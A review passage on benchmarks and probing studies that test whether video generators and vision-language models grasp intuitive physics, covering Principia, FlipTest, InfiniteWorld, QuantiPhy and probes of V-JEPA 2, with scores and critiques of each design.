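Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid the single recording by testing a law inside the generated clip. In a video of one falling ball, a program can't check the speed without knowing the scale of the picture and the frame rate. With two balls in the same clip, it doesn't need to. Under the free-fall law, the times of two falls satisfy

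$$\frac{t_1}{t_2}=\sqrt{\frac{h_1}{h_2}}$$

because $g$ cancels. Balls dropped from heights in the ratio 1:4 must take times in the ratio 1:2, whatever the camera.

The benchmark, from September 2026, covers eight phenomena. The team filmed 401 scenes with matched ramps, springs and balls, and edited the backgrounds of some to make 529. A generator receives the first frame and a prompt, and a tracking program follows both objects through the clip it produces. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two quantities that should be equal, the score is

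$$S = 1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{|F_1|+|F_2|}$$

For the 1:4 drop, suppose the lower ball lands after 1 second and the higher one after 1.6 seconds instead of 2. The height ratio is 0.25 and the squared time ratio is 0.39, so $S$ is 0.78. For thrown balls and collisions, the score is only the share of clips in which the right object goes farther.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested six generators. The table lists the two best, along with Gemini 3 Flash, which was the best of four vision-language models at judging whether a clip obeys the rule.

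| Phenomenon | What must hold | Wan 2.2 (14B) | Gemini Omni | Gemini 3 Flash as judge (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Height grows with the square of time | 0.54 | 0.30 | 64.4 |
| Bouncing | Both balls rebound to the same fraction of their drop | 0.50 | 0.28 | 59.4 |
| Sliding | Light and heavy blocks arrive together | 0.71 | 0.85 | 84.0 |
| Rolling | A solid cylinder beats a hollow one by a fixed ratio | 0.73 | 0.78 | 46.5 |
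| Thrown balls | The ball launched from higher up lands farther away | 0.23 | 0.15 | 66.5 |
| Collisions | A faster ball pushes a block farther, and a heavier block moves less | 0.02 | 0.05 | 55.6 |
| Springs | Stretch is proportional to mass | 0.10 | 0.31 | 89.5 |
| Pendulums | The period grows with the square root of length | 0.52 | 0.55 | 62.6 |
| Overall | | 0.42 | 0.41 | 66.1 |

Sliding and rolling have the highest generator scores, but a generator could do well on both by moving the two objects in step. That would give a perfect score for sliding, where the blocks should arrive together, and about 0.93 for rolling if the hollow cylinder has a thin wall, but only 0.40 for the 1:4 drop. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that generators have learned friction or rotation. The low scores for springs and collisions are harder to dismiss, because there the objects must behave differently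 by the right amount, or at least in the right order.

All six generators scored about 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality, but between 0.15 and 0.42 on Principia. Increasing Wan 2.2 from 5 to 14 billion weights doubled its Principia score, while increasing Cosmos 2.5 from 2 to 14 billion raised its score only from 0.15 to 0.20. Principia covers only everyday mechanics. Some failures occur because objects vanish or deform, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues don't separate these from violations of physical laws. Principia also checks a relation within one clip, whereas *The Flip Test* (2026) is one of a family of tests that change a fact about the scene.

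### People and AI models as judges

Other benchmarks use no real recording and instead ask a judge whether a clip looks physically right. This works for any prompt, including events that nobody has filmed. PhyWorldBench (2025) has 1,050 prompts, some of which describe impossible events to test whether the generator can depart from its usual patterns. VideoPhy-2 (2025) uses prompts about everyday actions and scores each clip from 1 to 5 for following the prompt and for physical common sense. A clip passes if it scores at least 4 on both. In human ratings, the best generator passed on 22 per cent of the hardest prompts.

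By November 2026, Zhang and colleagues had reported a score of 59.8 per cent for MiniMax H3 on the hard prompts. The generators have improved, but the judge had also changed, to GPT-6 Sol, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from the judge. The separate ratings for physics and for following the prompt also show what held weaker generators back. A small version of Wan 2.2 reached a score of 4 for physics in 73 per cent of clips, but for following the prompt in only 36 per cent. Its pass rate of 27 per cent therefore mostly reflects whether it showed the requested action.

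WorldModelBench (2025) scores physical adherence out of 5, using a judge trained on human labels. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports a score of 4.50 for Cosmos 3 Nano, while the same model scores about 30 out of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified. These scores don't contradict each other, because the tests use different scenes and a clip can show the wrong outcome without visibly breaking a physical law. But 4.50 out of 5 leaves little room for improvement on WorldModelBench, and the older Kling model already scored 4.81.

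The choice of test can also change how models compare. In Zhang's comparison, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Cosmos 3 Nano scored 34.8 and 33.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, but 53.3 and 16.1 on VideoPhy-2. Li and Wang note that PhyWorldBench's judges rated clips from the generator Open-Sora higher when it took more noise-removal steps, whereas CogVideoX scored lower on Physics-IQ with more steps. The judges were probably right about Open-Sora, since a person can see that a blurred clip is worse.

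An AI judge's reliability depends on the kind of mistake. Motamed and colleagues decided against using one to score physics because the models of the time weren't sensitive enough to violations, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's explanations often had little to do with the clip. Thozhiyoor's team tested newer judges on real clips and on simulated ones that break a specific rule. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 66 per cent of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 55 per cent and the larger Qwen model in 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. The judges did well on springs, where the answer is visible in a still frame, and badly on rolling, where it depends on small differences in time. GPT-6 Astra's stronger result on IntPhys 2 suggests that newer judges may do better on Principia too. For now, an AI judge can probably catch a missing splash or a vanished ball, but its approval is weak evidence that a fall took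 the right time.

### The case for optimism

Kevin Swersky, Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos, who worked on Physics-IQ, also worked on a hopeful paper about video generators. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Veo 3 on tasks it wasn't trained for, which is what "zero-shot" means. They gave it an image and an instruction, and examined 18,384 generated videos. The tasks included tracing the edges of objects, showing how to use a tool, predicting what a physical object would do, and drawing a path through a maze. They argue that video models are developing as language models did, from single-task systems into general ones.

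"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" tests Veo 3 on 62 tasks by generating 12 videos for each and judging by eye how many solve the task. It treats any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 1 as a sign that it is reliable. For seven other tasks it measures performance, usually taking the best of up to ten attempts. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor, Veo 2.

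Looking for at least one success is a reasonable way to find abilities that are just appearing, and the jump between two versions of the same model is the paper's best evidence. Early language models also succeeded only occasionally at many tasks that later ones do almost every time. But this standard is much easier to meet than an average over all attempts. A model that solves a task one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

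A few successes are informative only if they are unlikely to happen by chance. A correct path through a maze is very unlikely to appear by accident, so even two or three successes in 12 attempts are informative. If the task is to show whether a block sinks or floats, a model that picks at random gets about six in 12 right. A language model rewrote the prompts before Veo received them, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that it probably solved some tasks itself, such as a Sudoku. As a check, they gave several of the visual tasks, including mazes, to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and it could not solve them reliably.

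## Changing one physical fact and seeing whether the prediction follows

A box released near the edge of a desk stays put if its centre of mass is 2.9 cm inside the edge, but tips over and falls if it is 2.9 cm past the edge. Suppose a video generator receives a picture of each situation and makes the box fall both times. Both clips can look convincing, with a natural tumble and a shadow in the right place. A judge rating them one at a time for physical plausibility would probably pass both, although the box should have stayed put in one of them.

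Rating each clip separately misses this error because a box falling off a desk is an ordinary event. Comparing the clips with recordings, as in Physics-IQ, would expose the wrong one, but the other would still score well. The average score would not distinguish a model that ignores the box's position from one that gets some boxes right and others wrong.

To catch this, researchers treat the two pictures as a minimal pair with opposite outcomes and give credit only if the model gets both right. Random guessing between the two outcomes gets each picture right half the time, so it solves ½ × ½ = 25 per cent of pairs. A model that always gives the same answer gets exactly one picture right in every pair, so it scores 50 per cent when each picture is marked separately, the same as random guessing, but solves no pairs.

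### How FlipTest works

*The Flip Test*, which Mi Luo, Lijun Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, applies this idea to video generators. Their benchmark, FlipTest, has 1,680 starting frames from 25 tasks, ten simulated and 15 based on real scenes. In each simulated task, a single quantity, the margin $m$, decides what happens in physical state $s$:

$$y(s)=\mathbf{1}[m(s)>0]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For the box, $m$ is how far its centre of mass is past the edge. For a ball resting on the mouth of a pipe, $m$ is the pipe's inner radius minus the ball's radius, so the ball drops through when $m$ is positive. For a block on a slope, $m$ is the slope's angle in degrees minus 26.57, the angle at which that block starts to slide.

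The frames form three levels:

| Level | Frames | Arrangement | Behaviour it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 600 | 300 pairs, with one frame on each side of the boundary | Showing the same outcome whatever the picture |
| Controls | 600 | 150 groups of four equally spaced frames, two on each side | Changing the outcome after any visible change |
| Sweeps | 480 | 30 positions across the boundary in each of 16 scenes | Changing the outcome in the wrong place, or not at all |

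The controls use margins of $-3\delta$, $-\delta$, $+\delta$ and $+3\delta$. If $\delta$ is 2 cm, the box's centre of mass is 6 cm inside the edge, 2 cm inside, 2 cm past and 6 cm past. Each step moves the box by 4 cm, but only the middle step changes what should happen. The team measures how often a model changes its prediction on the middle step and subtracts how often it does so on the other two. The result is about zero for a model that never changes its answer and for one that changes it at random.

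Each generator produces one clip from a single frame and a prompt that names the possible outcomes. Two AI models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then label the outcome the clip shows, whether or not it makes physical sense. In the pairs, a frame counts as right only if both models label the outcome correctly.

### What the video models did

| Generator | Real pairs solved (%) | Simulated pairs solved (%) | Average (%) |
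|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 31.3 | 5.3 | 18.3 |
| MiniMax H3 | 25.3 | 3.3 | 14.3 |
| Wan 2.2 (14B) | 24.7 | 3.3 | 14.0 |
| Wan 2.2 with extra reasoning training | 22.7 | 5.3 | 14.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 22.0 | 5.3 | 13.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 16.0 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 17.3 | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| VPP2 (for robots) | 14.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 11.3 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| LingBot-Video (for robots) | 10.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
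| CogVideoX 1.5 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

All 11 generators had average scores below the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. Among pairs that the judges could read clearly, the generators showed the same outcome for both frames in 72 per cent of real pairs and 89 per cent of simulated ones. No generator solved any simulated box pair.

Size and specialised training made little difference. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super, built for robots and other physical machines, did no better than Wan 2.2, a general-purpose generator. Extra training on reasoning tasks did not change Wan 2.2's average.

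Every generator changed its outcome about as often on the harmless steps as on the decisive one, with differences between −0.07 and +0.07 that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was given the same frames and answered in words, changed its answer on 61 per cent of decisive steps and 15 per cent of harmless ones. In the sweeps, the three video models tested showed the event only 0 to 6 percentage points more often on the side where it should happen. The difference was 62 points for Gemini 4 Argon, which also answered in words.

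The generators did slightly better on real scenes. When a generator showed opposite outcomes for the two frames of a real pair, it usually matched each outcome to the correct frame. Together, the 11 generators solved 307 real pairs and reversed 55, compared with 60 and 42 in simulation. So the generators do use something in the photographs. Luo and colleagues suggest that it is a familiar cue, such as a cup that plainly hangs over a table edge. The controls cover only simulated scenes, so the finding that generators respond equally to harmless and decisive changes may not hold for photographs.

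### Seeing, deciding and drawing

To predict an outcome and show it, a system has to read the state from the picture, work out what follows, and draw the result. Luo's team first tested the drawing separately. They rewrote each prompt to state the correct outcome, such as that the box "tips over the edge and falls to the floor", and generated all the clips again. Gemini Omni's average rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent (86.7 on real pairs and 60.7 on simulated ones), and every other generator improved as well. The best generator can usually draw the correct outcome when the prompt describes it, though it still failed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

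The team then gave the original frames to three systems built on Gemini 4 Argon that don't have to draw anything. The first answered directly. The second, an agent, wrote and ran Python code to measure the picture before answering. The third also rebuilt the scene in MuJoCo, a physics engine, and ran the simulation.

| System | Real pairs solved (%) | Sweep frames right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.3 | 74.2 |
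| Measuring with code | 93.3 | over 99 |
| Measuring and simulating | over 91 | over 98 |

The direct answers were least accurate near the boundary, with only 38 per cent right at the closest positions. Gemini predicted that 42 blocks would slide when they should have stayed still. Measuring with code removed nearly all of these errors, and adding a physics engine helped very little. The third system had to write down a prediction before running its simulation, and in 761 simulated scenes the simulation changed that prediction only four times, three of them for the better. A run took about ten minutes with or without the physics engine, and most of that time went on turning pixels into measurements.

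Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the state. Their experiments show that the fact that determines the outcome is visible in the frame, and that a system that has measured it can easily predict what happens. But the successful systems use a different network, so the experiments don't show at which step a video model loses this information. A generator might represent the overhang of the box accurately and still produce the more common outcome. The experiment that puts the outcome in the prompt doesn't resolve this, because it separates drawing the outcome from the earlier steps but doesn't separate reading the state from predicting the outcome.

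### Weaknesses in the design

The AI judges also make errors. They agreed on 85.8 per cent of 6,600 clips, and Gemini 3.6 Flash matched human labels on 79 per cent of a sample of 600. Unclear clips and disagreements count as wrong, so the 25 per cent line is too high for generators with messy output. CogVideoX scored 2 per cent on the 150 simulated pairs, but 115 of them were unclear or the judges disagreed, so the score is weak evidence about whether it responded to the change. Gemini Omni had far fewer such cases and showed the same outcome in both clips for 100 of the 150 pairs, which is better evidence that it failed to respond.

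The jump to 73.7 per cent is also slightly overstated, because only one judge scored the clips generated with the outcome in the prompt. By that judge's labels alone, Gemini Omni's original score on real pairs would have been 34.7 instead of 31.3, a small correction compared with the gain. The higher scores also show that the judges can recognise correct clips, so judging errors can't explain most of the original failure.

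Only 59 of the 300 frames in the "real" pairs come from footage in which the team filmed the outcome. The other 241 are edited photographs or synthetic stills, and the team assigned their outcomes based on how it had made the pictures. Some of these labels could be wrong, and editing might leave traces that help or confuse a model. The measuring agent's score of 93.3 per cent suggests that most labels are sound. The simulated pairs don't have the same uncertainty about labels, because the team confirmed the outcome of every frame by running a physics simulation.

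The paper says its prompts never name the deciding quantity, but the published prompt for the simulated box states that the result depends on "how far it overhangs". This hint would help the language-based systems, and it makes the generators' failure on every box pair harder to excuse.

Each generator also made only one clip per frame, so the result on any one pair may be due to chance, though this mostly averages out over 300 pairs. The sweeps also help, because a generator that was merely unsure near the boundary should become more reliable further away, and the three tested showed no such trend. Lost detail in the compressed picture could explain errors of a few millimetres, but not a flat response at the far ends of the sweep.

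Luo and colleagues acknowledge that FlipTest covers mostly rigid objects, starts from a single frame and changes one deciding factor at a time. Changing one factor makes the correct outcome unambiguous, whereas the ball on a ridge could roll either way. Real scenes, however, usually involve several factors.

### Chains of events and harmless changes

Other teams have changed one fact in more complicated scenes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, built 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off others. They deleted, moved or resized one object, or changed its mass, and simulated the scene again. Changing the mass doesn't alter the first frame, so the generator can get that information only from the prompt.

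They scored nine open generators on whether the motion changed where it should and stayed the same elsewhere. The generators did badly on both. Even on the second, the highest overlap with the correct motion was only around 0.25 to 0.30. These scores need not reflect a failure to understand cause and effect, because in 84.4 per cent of the 90 clips the team examined closely, the first error was more basic, such as an object changing or an expected event never happening.

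Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt helped less than stating the outcome did in FlipTest. The average score on questions about the events rose from 0.193 to 0.325, but the overlap of motion in space and time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. A generator has many more chances to draw something wrong when it has to show a chain of collisions.

*What-If World* (2026) uses 319 pairs based on real frames from cars and robots. The best of nine generators scored 51.7 per cent on its paired measure. That measure covers the outcome, physics, surroundings and how well the clips follow the prompt, so the score isn't comparable with FlipTest's. As with FlipTest, a generator could produce two plausible clips without responding correctly to the change. Generators did best on changes that look familiar.

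The opposite test changes something that shouldn't matter. In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) rendered falls, collisions and objects passing behind others with different cameras, colours, objects and settings. Changing the camera angle doesn't change the physics, but it had a particularly large effect on the quality of the generated videos. They compared the quality of the clips rather than whether the predicted event stayed the same, so this is less direct evidence than FlipTest's controls.

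### Whether vision-language models use the video

The vision-language models did well in FlipTest, but its scenes obey ordinary physics, so a model could get many of them right by combining a rough look at the picture with what it had learned from text. Several benchmarks test how much such models rely on the video itself.

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) collects about 55,000 multiple-choice questions on clips from nine sources, including first-person video, robot recordings and earlier tests of intuitive physics. Each clip is paired with a nearly identical one that has the same question but a different correct answer, and a model scores only if it gets both right. People scored 92.9 per cent and the best open model scored 40.2, while guessing would score 25. More than a year later, *V-JEPA-LM*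 (2026) reports 39.6 per cent for a Qwen3-VL model with only 4 billion weights. These model scores are all for open models, and larger commercial models may do much better.

Pairs of clips rule out answers based on the question alone. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a review, describes other checks for such shortcuts, including removing the video, showing a single frame and shuffling the frames. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) removed the video and shuffled the frames in tests with altered laws of physics, using simulated scenes with unusual gravity, friction, bounce or air resistance, or with a sideways force on moving objects. In one clip, a ball rises 1.69 times as high on each bounce as on the one before.

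The benchmark, from October 2026, has 15,229 questions about 3,382 videos. Each model answers each question three times, with no frames, with 12 frames in order, and with the same frames shuffled. Zhang's team also used a Cosmos model to redraw each video in a different visual style, then repeated the two tests that use frames.

| Input | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 36.65 | 36.48 |
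| Original frames in order | 55.90 | 43.15 |
| Original frames shuffled | 43.75 | 41.41 |
| Redrawn frames in order | 47.84 | 40.61 |
| Redrawn frames shuffled | 40.94 | 40.10 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gained 19.25 points from the video and lost 12.15 of them when the frames were out of order, so it was using the motion and not just the objects in the scene. Qwen3.8-27B gained less, and the frame order hardly affected its score. The drop on redrawn videos is harder to interpret, because redrawing may also change details that matter to the answer.

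One task tests how strongly a model defaults to ordinary physics. The model has to choose which aspect of the physics is unusual, or answer that nothing is. On clips with altered physics, Qwen chose "normal Earth physics" 94.8 per cent of the time without frames and 63.7 per cent of the time with them. Its accuracy was 21.3 per cent, worse than guessing among four options. With frames, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, gave the Earth answer only 10.1 per cent of the time and was right 59.1 per cent of the time, so defaulting to ordinary physics explains only a minority of its errors.

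GPT-5.6 Sol had more trouble with the size of a change. In another task, the model sees two clips from the same altered world and has to determine whether a third comes from that world too. It recognised a matching clip 86 per cent of the time. When the third clip had the same kind of change but in a different amount, it correctly rejected the clip only 32 per cent of the time. Language models made a similar mistake with the text descriptions of parallel worlds, getting the direction of an effect right but its size wrong.

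The total score is less informative than the scores on these two tasks. Always answering that an object is at about the same height scores 47.1 per cent on the questions comparing its height at two moments, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 46.5. Answering with a set of fixed numbers scores 58.4 per cent on the estimation task, against Sol's 51.6. Zhang and colleagues found these rules after looking at the answers, so the comparison with Sol is not fair, but it shows how lopsided the answers are. The height questions are also partly unfair to the models, because they refer to exact times and the frames have no time stamps.

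### Numbers from a video

A model can recognise that a ball is speeding up without being able to estimate its speed. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can estimate such quantities, using 3,355 questions about 569 short videos. Each question gives one real measurement and requires another. For instance, given that billiard balls are 57.4 mm across, a model has to work out the orange ball's speed after one second.

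The calculation needs only a scale factor $\gamma$, the real length that one pixel represents:

$$S^{\text{world}}=\gamma S^{\text{pixel}},\qquad V^{\text{world}}=\gamma V^{\text{pixel}},\qquad A^{\text{world}}=\gamma A^{\text{pixel}}$$

$S$, $V$ and $A$ are size, velocity and acceleration. If the ball is 40 pixels wide, one pixel is 1.435 mm, and a ball that moves 300 pixels per second travels at about 43 cm/s. For questions that involve motion towards or away from the camera, the model also gets depth information.

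An answer's score is the share of ten error limits it meets. On the project page, these limits run from 50 per cent down to 5 per cent, so an answer that is 30 per cent off earns 0.4. The same answer would earn 0.6 under the looser limits listed in the paper, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret. The best model, ChatGPT-5.1, scored 53.1 and people scored 55.6. Coming close to people isn't very impressive here, since they judged by eye while the model received exact pixels.

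The more useful results come from changing the input. In one test, Li and colleagues removed the video. In another, they multiplied the given measurement by some factor, so the right answer changed by the same factor.

| Model | Video and measurement | Measurement only | Rescaled measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
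| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

Without the video, the models could not measure anything, but most kept more than half of their scores, and ChatGPT-5 scored higher. They could get these scores by guessing typical sizes and speeds. For falling objects, ChatGPT-5.1 often answered with a value near 9.8 m/s² even when the video implied a different one. When a measurement was rescaled, typical values were no longer close to the answer, and scores fell sharply.

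The collapse in scores on the altered questions is somewhat ambiguous. One question gives a car's length as 5,670 m, and a model could reasonably treat that as a typing error, although it would then fail the task. Removing the video is a clearer test, and ChatGPT-5.1 lost 17 points without it, so the model did get some information from the video. Asking it to work through the calculation in steps cut its score to 27.7, because early mistakes in measuring pixels carried through to the answer. These results come from 2025 models, and Gemini 4 Argon's gains in FlipTest suggest that a newer model that measures the frames with code would do much better on QuantiPhy, where the remaining arithmetic is usually simple.

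## Looking inside video models for physical quantities

FlipTest did not show whether a video generator fails to detect how far the box hangs over the edge of the desk, or detects it but does not use it. Researchers can try to find out by examining the network's activity. For encoders such as V-JEPA 2, which do not generate video, this activity is one of the few kinds of evidence available.

Most video generators don't store the physical state as a list of variables. Wang and colleagues describe the full history of frames as the closest thing they have to a stored state. If a generator represents a ball's velocity at all, it therefore does so as a pattern across thousands of numbers. A probe can find this pattern even if the model never uses it, just as a person can measure a falling ball's speed from a phone video although the phone never uses that speed. To show that the model uses the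 pattern, researchers have to alter the model's internal activity and check whether its predictions change, as Li and colleagues did with a network trained on Othello games.

### Where physics becomes readable

The most detailed study of this kind is *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, which Sonia Joseph and colleagues at Meta and several universities published in February 2026. They examined three sizes of V-JEPA 2, along with the pixel predictor VideoMAE v2. Each network is a stack of layers (24 in the smallest V-JEPA 2) in which each layer reworks the output of the one before. The team kept the networks' weights fixed and trained a separate probe on each layer's output to distinguish possible from impossible clips in the original IntPhys benchmark.

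Probes on V-JEPA 2's early layers did little better than guessing. Accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the model, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. The jump came at the same relative depth in all three model sizes and for all three IntPhys principles. The largest VideoMAE v2 had a similar jump, but the smaller versions had no reliable one.

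Joseph and colleagues call this region the "Physics Emergence Zone". They found no such jump with probes for classifying images, counting objects or recognising actions, but they did find one with a probe for detecting shuffled frames. The jump therefore seems to mark the depth at which the network starts to combine information across the whole clip. Tracking an object requires this ability, but the ability alone isn't an understanding of physics.

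To find out which quantities become readable, the team simulated a ball, filmed from above, moving in a straight line in one of eight directions and at one of seven speeds. Probes could read the speed from the earliest layers, but the direction only from the jump onwards. Before the jump, the traces of direction in the activity depend on where the ball is in the frame, so a probe trained on one half of the frame works badly on the other half, whereas after the jump it works on both. The pattern was similar in clips with several objects, but the probes read each object's velocity poorly, with an $R^2$ below about 0.35.

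### 95 per cent on one benchmark, 58 on the next

Hristov and colleagues fitted linear probes to the largest V-JEPA 2 model on IntPhys 2. The probes were right on about 58 per cent of clips, or 55 per cent when the clips kept their original colours. Probes fitted to VideoMAE v2 did no better than guessing.

Part of the gap probably comes from the seam in the IntPhys clips, a change in background noise that Villar-Corrales and colleagues found where an impossible clip joins two recordings. Joseph's team reasoned that the matched clips left no room for visual shortcuts because the two versions differ only from a single frame onwards, but the recordings are joined at that frame. Detecting the seam requires information from neighbouring moments, so a probe that relied on it would also start to work at the depth where the network combines moments. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found the seam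 in the large test set, whereas the labelled clips that researchers use for probes come from a smaller development set. The same procedure produced both sets, so the smaller one probably has the seam too.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, fitted probes to a much smaller VideoMAE, using the same kind of IntPhys clips. The result adds to the suspicion, because the first layer gave 69.8 per cent and the best layer only 70.1. One layer is hardly enough to follow an object behind a screen, so the probe was probably picking up something simpler.

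IntPhys 2 is also visually busier, so averaging the model's activity over the whole picture can hide a small event. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes with more powerful ones that keep the patches separate and can relate one moment to another. Each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a probe passes only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones. Random guessing would pass one scene in six, or about 17 per cent.

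| Model | What it learned to do | Linear probe (%) | Probe that relates moments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predict a description | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict a description | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| VideoMAE | Fill in pixels | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAE v2 | Fill in pixels | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LTX-Video | Generate video | 49.7 | 48.4 |

All of these models contain some readable information about which IntPhys 2 events are possible. This is compatible with Hristov's 58 per cent, because ranking clips within a scene is easier than judging single clips. The higher scores should be treated with caution because a powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself, there were only 51 test scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between training runs. Punzo and colleagues also found that no training method was consistently best, which is further evidence against the idea that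 models gain physical knowledge only by predicting descriptions.

### Encoders trained only on still images

Networks that learned from still images can also separate possible from impossible clips to some extent. In Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, the first-named researcher is the one who led the second study of the orbit network. The team ran each clip, frame by frame, through four frozen image encoders and averaged each frame's activity into one list of numbers, $z_t$. Over a clip, these lists trace a path with steps $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$. The team's hypothesis is that ordinary events give smooth paths and impossible events give jagged ones. One measure of jaggedness is the angle between consecutive steps:

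$$\theta_t = \arccos\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}$$

The other four are how much this angle varies, how much the step length varies, how much each step differs from the last, and how far a simple linear forecast lands from the next point.

Each encoder picked the impossible clip 78 to 81 per cent of the time on LikePhys, a set of 650 pairs of simulated clips with violations such as reversed gravity, but only 59 to 62 per cent of the time on IntPhys 2. The paper's headline figure for IntPhys 2 is 93.3 per cent, close to the human score, which it gets by using the answer of whichever encoder is most confident on each pair.

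That figure is hard to believe. The four encoders average 60.5 per cent, so if the most confident one is right 93.3 per cent of the time, the other three must be right only about half the time, no better than guessing. The paper also reports 85.3, 92.0 and 89.9 per cent for the three difficulty levels, and no average of those can reach 93.3. The single-encoder scores are more believable, but they are slightly inflated too, since the team seems to have chosen the layers by comparing results on IntPhys 2.

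Internò and colleagues don't claim that the encoders represent physics, and their comparison with human brain recordings supports that caution. When one object went behind a screen and two came out, both the encoder signal and a brain signal that grows with the number of objects a person is tracking rose. When two went in and one came out, both fell. While the objects were hidden, the brain signal stayed up but the encoder signal dropped to almost nothing. So the encoder signal seems to follow how many objects are visible, rather than how impossible the event is. A path is also equally smooth in reverse, so these measures can't distinguish a video of a cup breaking from the same video played backward.

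The method can still help engineers choose between generated clips. Using it to pick the best of 16 candidates raised the video generator MAGI-1's Physics-IQ score from 50.0 to 64.5, compared with 62.3 when picking by V-JEPA 2's prediction error. But on a standard measure, the chosen clips had less than half as much motion as the generator's usual output. Physics-IQ can give a generator a higher score for keeping things still, which may explain part of the gain.

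### Is there a physics engine inside?

The physics engine in a video game stores the mass, position and velocity of each object and moves everything forward in small steps by fixed rules. In 2013 the cognitive scientists Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people do something similar. When someone looks at a stack of blocks, they roughly estimate where each block is, mentally run the scene forward a few times with slightly different estimates, and judge the stack's stability by how often it falls. This would explain why people often expect a delicately balanced but stable stack to collapse, since it collapses in most of the imagined runs.

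Others think that people mostly rely on rules of thumb, each suited to one kind of situation. Robert Siegler found in the 1970s that young children judge a balance scale by the weights alone and ignore their distance from the pivot. Many adults draw the water in a tilted glass with a tilted surface. Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and Noah Frazier-Logue studied what people can conclude about containers from very little information. For example, anyone can tell that water will stay in a closed bottle without knowing the bottle's shape, which a simulation would need. Many researchers now think that people use both simulation and rules of thumb, and Battaglia and Tenenbaum have themselves worked on combining the two accounts.

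Joseph and colleagues turned the physics-engine idea into five predictions about V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE v2:

| Feature of a physics engine | What probes should find | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Staged derivation | Velocity first, then acceleration worked out from it | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity |
| Cartesian coordinates | Velocity as two components, $(v_x, v_y)$ | Speed comes early and direction later |
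| Shared variables | Judging whether a clip is possible reuses the direction of motion | The two overlap no more than random parts of the activity would |
| Compact state | A few numbers for each quantity | Direction takes up 40 to 50 dimensions at the jump, and up to 80 near the output |
| Object slots | Direction readable only from particular patches or moments | After the jump, direction is readable from patches across the frame |

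The team concludes that the networks use separate representations for separate tasks, and takes this as evidence that they rely on rules of thumb. The results do make it unlikely that V-JEPA 2 has a physics engine that stores each quantity as a single labelled number, but most of them are weak evidence for rules of thumb.

Every acceleration clip had the same length and began with the ball at rest, so a ball with twice the acceleration covered twice the distance, and a probe could read the acceleration from the average speed. Speed and direction contain the same information as two velocity components, so they differ only in format. A ball cannot vanish whichever way it is rolling, so even a real physics engine's test of whether a clip is possible would depend little on direction. Forty dimensions may hold many copies of the same two numbers. With only one ball in the scene, the network does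 not have to keep objects apart.

Joseph's team also found that many units in V-JEPA 2 each respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and that their preferred directions together cover the full circle. Cells in the visual cortex of monkeys behave similarly. If brains represent direction across many cells, a brain that simulates physics would do so too, so this kind of code is compatible with either account of how people understand physics.

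### Suppressing and steering the activity

Joseph's team also changed the network's activity directly, in two ways. One targeted attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that carry information from one patch or time step to another (a time step here covers two frames). At the jump, some heads start to draw mainly on nearby patches and time steps. The team blocked this local attention in the jump region and left the rest of the network alone.

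| Attention blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible (%) | Image classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

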